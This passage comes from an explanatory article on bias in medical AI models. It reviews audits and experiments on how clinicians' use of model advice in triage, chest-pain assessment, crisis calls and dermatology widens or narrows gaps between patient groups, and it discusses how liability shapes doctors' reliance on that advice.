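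Most of the models in the table are out of date, and none of these audits covers the strongest models available in December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer generations, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 are several generations old. The newest model in the table is Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026. It produced one of the six differences in favour of Black patients. Older results can still matter to hospitals that run small open-weight models on their own computers, because these hospitals may keep the same version for years.

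### Doctors given the same cases

Hardly any of this research compares models with doctors. Huang and colleagues write that LLMs "inherit and exacerbate" human biases, but no clinicians read their notes, so they can't know whether the models reacted more strongly than people would. They cite one direct comparison, Kim, Cai and colleagues' study of how clinicians and chatbots responded to patient vignettes. It dates from 2023, so it can't settle how today's models compare with doctors. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 vignettes and tested only whether GPT-4's answers changed.

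Because the models and people were not tested on the same cases, the best available comparison is between these audits and separate experiments on people. Their results on pain look similar on average, as neither the models nor the medical trainees in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients'. But trainees with more false beliefs about race showed a half-point gap, and no model in Young and Matthews's 50 cases showed a gap even half that large.

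The evidence on models and doctors matches more closely for stigmatising language. The models Huang and colleagues tested chose weaker treatment for sickle cell pain when the notes contained such language, as did the residents in Goddu and colleagues' experiment. Of the four conditions in Huang and colleagues' study, the wording changed treatment least for sickle cell disease. These results suggest that people and models share this weakness, but the two studies used different scales, so they can't show which has more of it.

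In triage, it is not even clear whether models or nurses are more biased. Wang and colleagues judged accuracy against the triage levels that nurses had assigned, so the nurses were right by definition. A model that rated Black patients as more urgent than the nurses did could be correcting a human bias or adding its own, depending on whether the nurses had underrated those patients' urgency. Researchers could find out by running the same vignette experiment on nurses and models.

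## What happens when doctors use the model's advice

Most medical models advise a clinician, who can follow the advice, ignore it or order another test. The important comparison for patients is between a doctor using the model and the same doctor working alone. An audit of the model by itself can't measure this difference, because the doctor may correct the model's mistakes, repeat them or add others.

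For patients who are ill, the result depends on three quantities. Let m be the share whom the model flags, o the share of those correct flags that doctors dismiss, and r the share of the model's missed patients whom doctors catch anyway. Then

share of ill patients detected = m × (1 − o) + (1 − m) × r.

In the invented example below, 100 patients in each of two groups are ill, and the model flags 80 in the first group and 70 in the second.

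| What doctors do | Detected in first group | Detected in second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model every time | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Accept every correct flag and catch half of the patients the model missed | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Catch the same patients, but dismiss 10% of correct flags in the first group and 30% in the second | 82 | 64 | 18 |

Doctors who always follow the model pass on its bias. Those who also look for cases themselves reduce it, because the model missed more patients in the second group and there are more left to find there. The doctors in the last row add to the bias through selective override, setting advice aside more readily for some patients than for others. Always following the model could still be an improvement. If the same doctors working alone would have detected 75 patients in the first group and 60 in the second, following the model would narrow the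 gap from 15 to 10.

### Triage nurses with a model

The most directly relevant deployment is in emergency triage, where nurses' own ratings are already unequal. Dana Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be rated too low and 4.6% more likely to be rated too high, as Brooks (2024) reported in *Triage*.

In *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) evaluated a model that several emergency departments had introduced to help nurses assign triage levels. Nurses reviewed the model's flags before they chose a level. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, the share of high-severity cases that triage identified rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients. These second-hand figures are provisional, but they suggest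 that a model's advice can narrow a racial gap in triage in practice.

The study's design can't show that the model was responsible. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, rated the study at serious risk of bias because it compared patients before and after the change without a control group. Staffing, crowding or training could have changed over the same period. Three of the study's seven authors listed an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a medical-testing company.

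Another possible explanation is that the nurses just became more cautious. In the earlier example of two groups with shifted X-ray scores, lowering the threshold by half a point for everyone would raise detection from 69% to 84% in group B and from 84% to 93% in group A. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 9 even though nobody had become better at recognising illness in group B. False alarms would roughly double in both groups. Patients whom nurses used to underrate would still benefit, but a hospital could get the same result by telling nurses to rate more patients as urgent.

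There is little other evidence from real triage. Ashour and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of digital triage published up to December 2025, and the only randomised trial among them tested remote triage, not a predictive model. Their projection that models could reduce missed critical illness in some minority groups relied largely on the results of Hinson and colleagues, so it does not independently support those results. In four of the studies, models predicted critical illness with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for conventional triage. This comparison is between a model and a triage scale, so it does not show how a nurse who sees both would decide.

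There is even less evidence from general practice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another review from October 2026, found four eligible studies, all of them on tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. None compared accuracy between groups of patients, even though the researchers had the demographic data to do so.

### The same advice for two patients

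A randomised experiment avoids the problem of other changes over time. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors used the same script. The doctors answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment, then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Everyone got the same prepared text for the first two questions, but could ask the chatbot whatever they liked for the last two.

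| | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| Correct answers after advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The doctors improved by about 18 points for each patient, so the advice left the initial gap, which favoured the Black woman, about the same size. An earlier study with the same videos found bias among doctors. Goh and colleagues can't explain why their results differ, but they suggest that doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching over a video call.

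With only 25 doctors assessing each patient, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. If individual doctors' gains varied with a standard deviation of three-quarters of a question, the margin of error on the comparison would be about plus or minus ten percentage points. The experiment also tested only one case, and a single actor played each patient, so race, sex and the actor's manner changed together. Part of the gain may not reflect GPT-4's reasoning, because the doctors had to spot a subtle abnormality on an electrocardiogram, while GPT-4 received a written description of it. The researchers think this mattered little, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

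The experiment is most useful as a check on whether doctors override advice selectively. These doctors could have accepted the advice for one patient and resisted it for the other, but on average they didn't. The advice itself was even-handed, though, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with biased advice.

### Advice from a model built to be biased

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, directly tested how biased advice affects decisions. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Participants could send medical help or call the police,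 but were told to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent.

One group received no advice, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained two versions of it. One was trained to suggest calling the police far more often for Black and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. The other was trained to treat the groups alike. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others saw only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

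The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value above 1 means that participants called the police more often for Black men than for White men, or more often for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Others, Black men | Others, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
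| Recommendation, unbiased model | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Flag, biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations produced statistically significant gaps, and clinical training did not clearly protect against their influence. If clinicians would call the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call the police for about 40% of Black men. A biased model can therefore create a disparity in the decisions of people who showed none without it. However, the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, and Adam and colleagues accept that a name, voice or picture might have revealed biases that participants suppressed in this study.

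Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave clinicians enough room to use their own judgement. They do, but clinicians who saw flags from the biased model were no more likely to call the police when it flagged a call than when it didn't. They stayed unbiased by disregarding the model, which means its flags couldn't help anyone either. Clinicians did give some weight to flags from the unbiased model, perhaps because it suggested calling the police less often and so seemed more reasonable. The benefit of using flags is also less certain for race than for religion. Judging by the published margins of error, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for Black men could be due to chance, but the difference between 1.49 and 0.79 for Muslim men probably isn't.

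This experiment also gives some evidence on whether clinicians override advice selectively. If they had been more likely to reject the unbiased model's suggestions to send medical help when the man was Black, the odds ratio in that group would have been above 1. It was 0.72, with a range of 0.50 to 1.04.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied a more ordinary medical task in a paper published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge whether the cause of acute respiratory failure in each of nine cases was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had most influenced the model.

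Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not prevent this loss, even when they highlighted bone density, which reveals a patient's age but has nothing to do with pneumonia.

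This matters for regulation because Food and Drug Administration guidance had encouraged developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heatmap that highlights the bones is useful only to a doctor who asks why the model relied on that area.

The experiment measured how far people follow bad advice, not a gap between groups, but its results show how such a gap could stay hidden. If a model without heatmaps advised well on four patients in five and with this bias on the fifth, the clinicians' average accuracy would hardly change (0.8 × 2.9 − 0.2 × 11.3 ≈ 0). A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the model made no difference, even though diagnostic accuracy had fallen by 11.3 percentage points for a fifth of its patients.

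### A fair model and a wider gap

Removing the bias from a model may not be enough. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs from a set of 364 images of skin diseases and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. They then saw a model's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis. The model was right 47% of the time, and about equally often for light and dark skin.

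On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care doctors from 13% to 22%. Before seeing any advice, primary care doctors were three points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The suggestions improved their diagnoses on dark skin too, but by less, so the gap widened by another five points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists, although the difference between the two kinds of doctor was uncertain for leading diagnoses (P = 0.23).

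A small calculation shows how equal advice can have unequal effects. Let d be the doctor's accuracy alone, m the model's accuracy, and a the chance that a doctor who was wrong accepts a correct suggestion. If the doctor never gives up a correct answer, and doctor and model err independently,

accuracy with advice = d + (1 − d) × m × a.

Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 14% of photographs of light skin and 11% of those of dark skin, while a model correctly diagnoses 47% of both. If, when her own diagnosis is wrong, she accepts 25% of the model's correct suggestions for light skin and 15% for dark skin, her accuracy rises to 24% and 17%, and the gap widens from three percentage points to seven.

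These acceptance rates are invented, but they fit the explanation that Groh and colleagues propose, which is that primary care doctors may not know what a disease looks like on dark skin and so can't tell whether a suggestion is plausible. The Lyme disease rash, for instance, is typically red or pink on light skin but can be brown, black or purple on darker skin. Before seeing the advice, primary care doctors who saw mostly or only White patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin. A lack of knowledge can therefore have the same effect as prejudice when doctors decide which advice to trust.

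The doctors rarely gave up a correct leading diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, doing so in fewer than 2% of cases where the model was wrong. When all three of their own diagnoses were also wrong, dermatologists adopted the wrong suggestion as their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care doctors 14% of the time. So the model mostly misled doctors who had no correct diagnosis to begin with. Primary care doctors would be in that position more often when diagnosing conditions on dark skin.

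The layout of the screen also affected doctors' choices and accuracy. For some participants, the researchers reversed the order of the three buttons, which put the option to replace the leading diagnosis at the bottom. These doctors chose that option nine percentage points less often, and the accuracy of their leading diagnoses was 12 percentage points lower among dermatologists and seven lower among primary care doctors. The order of the buttons had no significant effect on the gap between skin tones. Still, a hospital that changes the screen layout after testing a model may no longer know how its doctors will perform.

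### Mistakes that could outlast the model

A doctor might also keep making a model's mistake after the hospital switches the model off. If the model often misdiagnosed elderly patients with pneumonia, and she rarely learned what they actually had, she may come to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. Her later diagnoses would enter the records as her own judgement, and the next model would learn from them.

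The experiments described here don't test this. Adam and colleagues gave each participant the same kind of advice for all eight calls and never took it away. Groh's doctors did diagnose each new photograph before seeing the model's suggestion, but the website had told them the right answers to the earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn a false lesson. Doctors in hospitals rarely get such quick feedback, and after life support is withdrawn they can't find out whether the patient would have recovered.

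### Legal reasons to avoid or follow advice

Doctors also have to think about what happens to them if the advice is wrong. Luan and colleagues' theory, described earlier, predicts that liability for unequal tools can make doctors use them less for disadvantaged patients.

In a simplified version, suppose the tool is right for 85% of advantaged patients and 80% of disadvantaged ones, and a doctor's confidence in her own first choice is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If she faces no penalty for following wrong advice, she uses the tool whenever it is more reliable than she is, which is for 70% of advantaged patients and 60% of disadvantaged ones. Now suppose that following a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient carries a penalty equal to half the value of the right treatment. She then uses the tool for only 40% of disadvantaged patients.

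Despite this drop in use, the share of disadvantaged patients who get the right treatment falls only from 84% to 83%, because the doctor stops using the tool only where she was already fairly confident. The loss would be larger if she were overconfident about these patients. The main version of the theory assumes that doctors judge both groups equally well and know how accurate the tool is for each, but the skin experiment gives reason to doubt the first assumption.

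Luan and colleagues also show that a law requiring equal accuracy could leave both groups worse off. Improving a tool for the disadvantaged group costs more, partly because there is less data. A developer might therefore comply mostly by letting accuracy fall for the advantaged group and improving it only modestly for the other. If insurers also pay doctors for using AI, doctors may use it in cases where they would have done better without it.

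Malpractice law may instead push doctors to follow the AI. In November 2026, Bettelheim reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* on mock trials run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged, and 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% sided with the patient. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had missed the disease too. They were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they learned how often the system made mistakes.

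These results concern invented trials, and Bettelheim's account does not compare patients of different races. But they suggest that a doctor takes a greater legal risk by dismissing a warning than by missing a disease that the model also missed. Fear of a lawsuit could stop doctors from dismissing correct flags, which would cut the gap in the last row of this section's first table from 18 patients to 5. If doctors also treated the absence of a flag as legal protection and stopped looking for the disease themselves, the gap would rise to 10.

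### When a human check helps

Clinicians are most likely to correct a model's errors when they have information that the model lacks, as doctors in the heart-attack study sometimes did. Their review is least likely to help when they are prone to the same errors or can't tell biased advice from good advice. For example, doctors who reviewed referrals from the cost-based score barely changed the racial mix of the patients who enrolled.

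The experiments suggest that when a model tells clinicians what to do, they pass on a substantial part of its bias. It is harder to say how much they would pass on in ordinary practice, because the biased models in these experiments were wrong in crude ways. A subtler bias might change fewer decisions but also be harder to notice. It is plausible that clinicians also override a model selectively because of a patient's race, and experiments on people using risk scores for criminal defendants have found something similar. The only evidence here on clinicians is the skin experiment, and ignorance explains its result at least as well as prejudice does.

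A hospital that already stores a model's advice with the doctor's final decision could also ask the doctor for an answer before showing the advice, as Groh and Goh did in their experiments. It could then count how often the advice changed decisions in each group, and whether it changed them for the better. But asking for a first answer takes time and may make doctors more reluctant to change their minds. Switching the advice off during randomly chosen shifts would avoid both problems, but patients on those shifts would go without any help the model gives.
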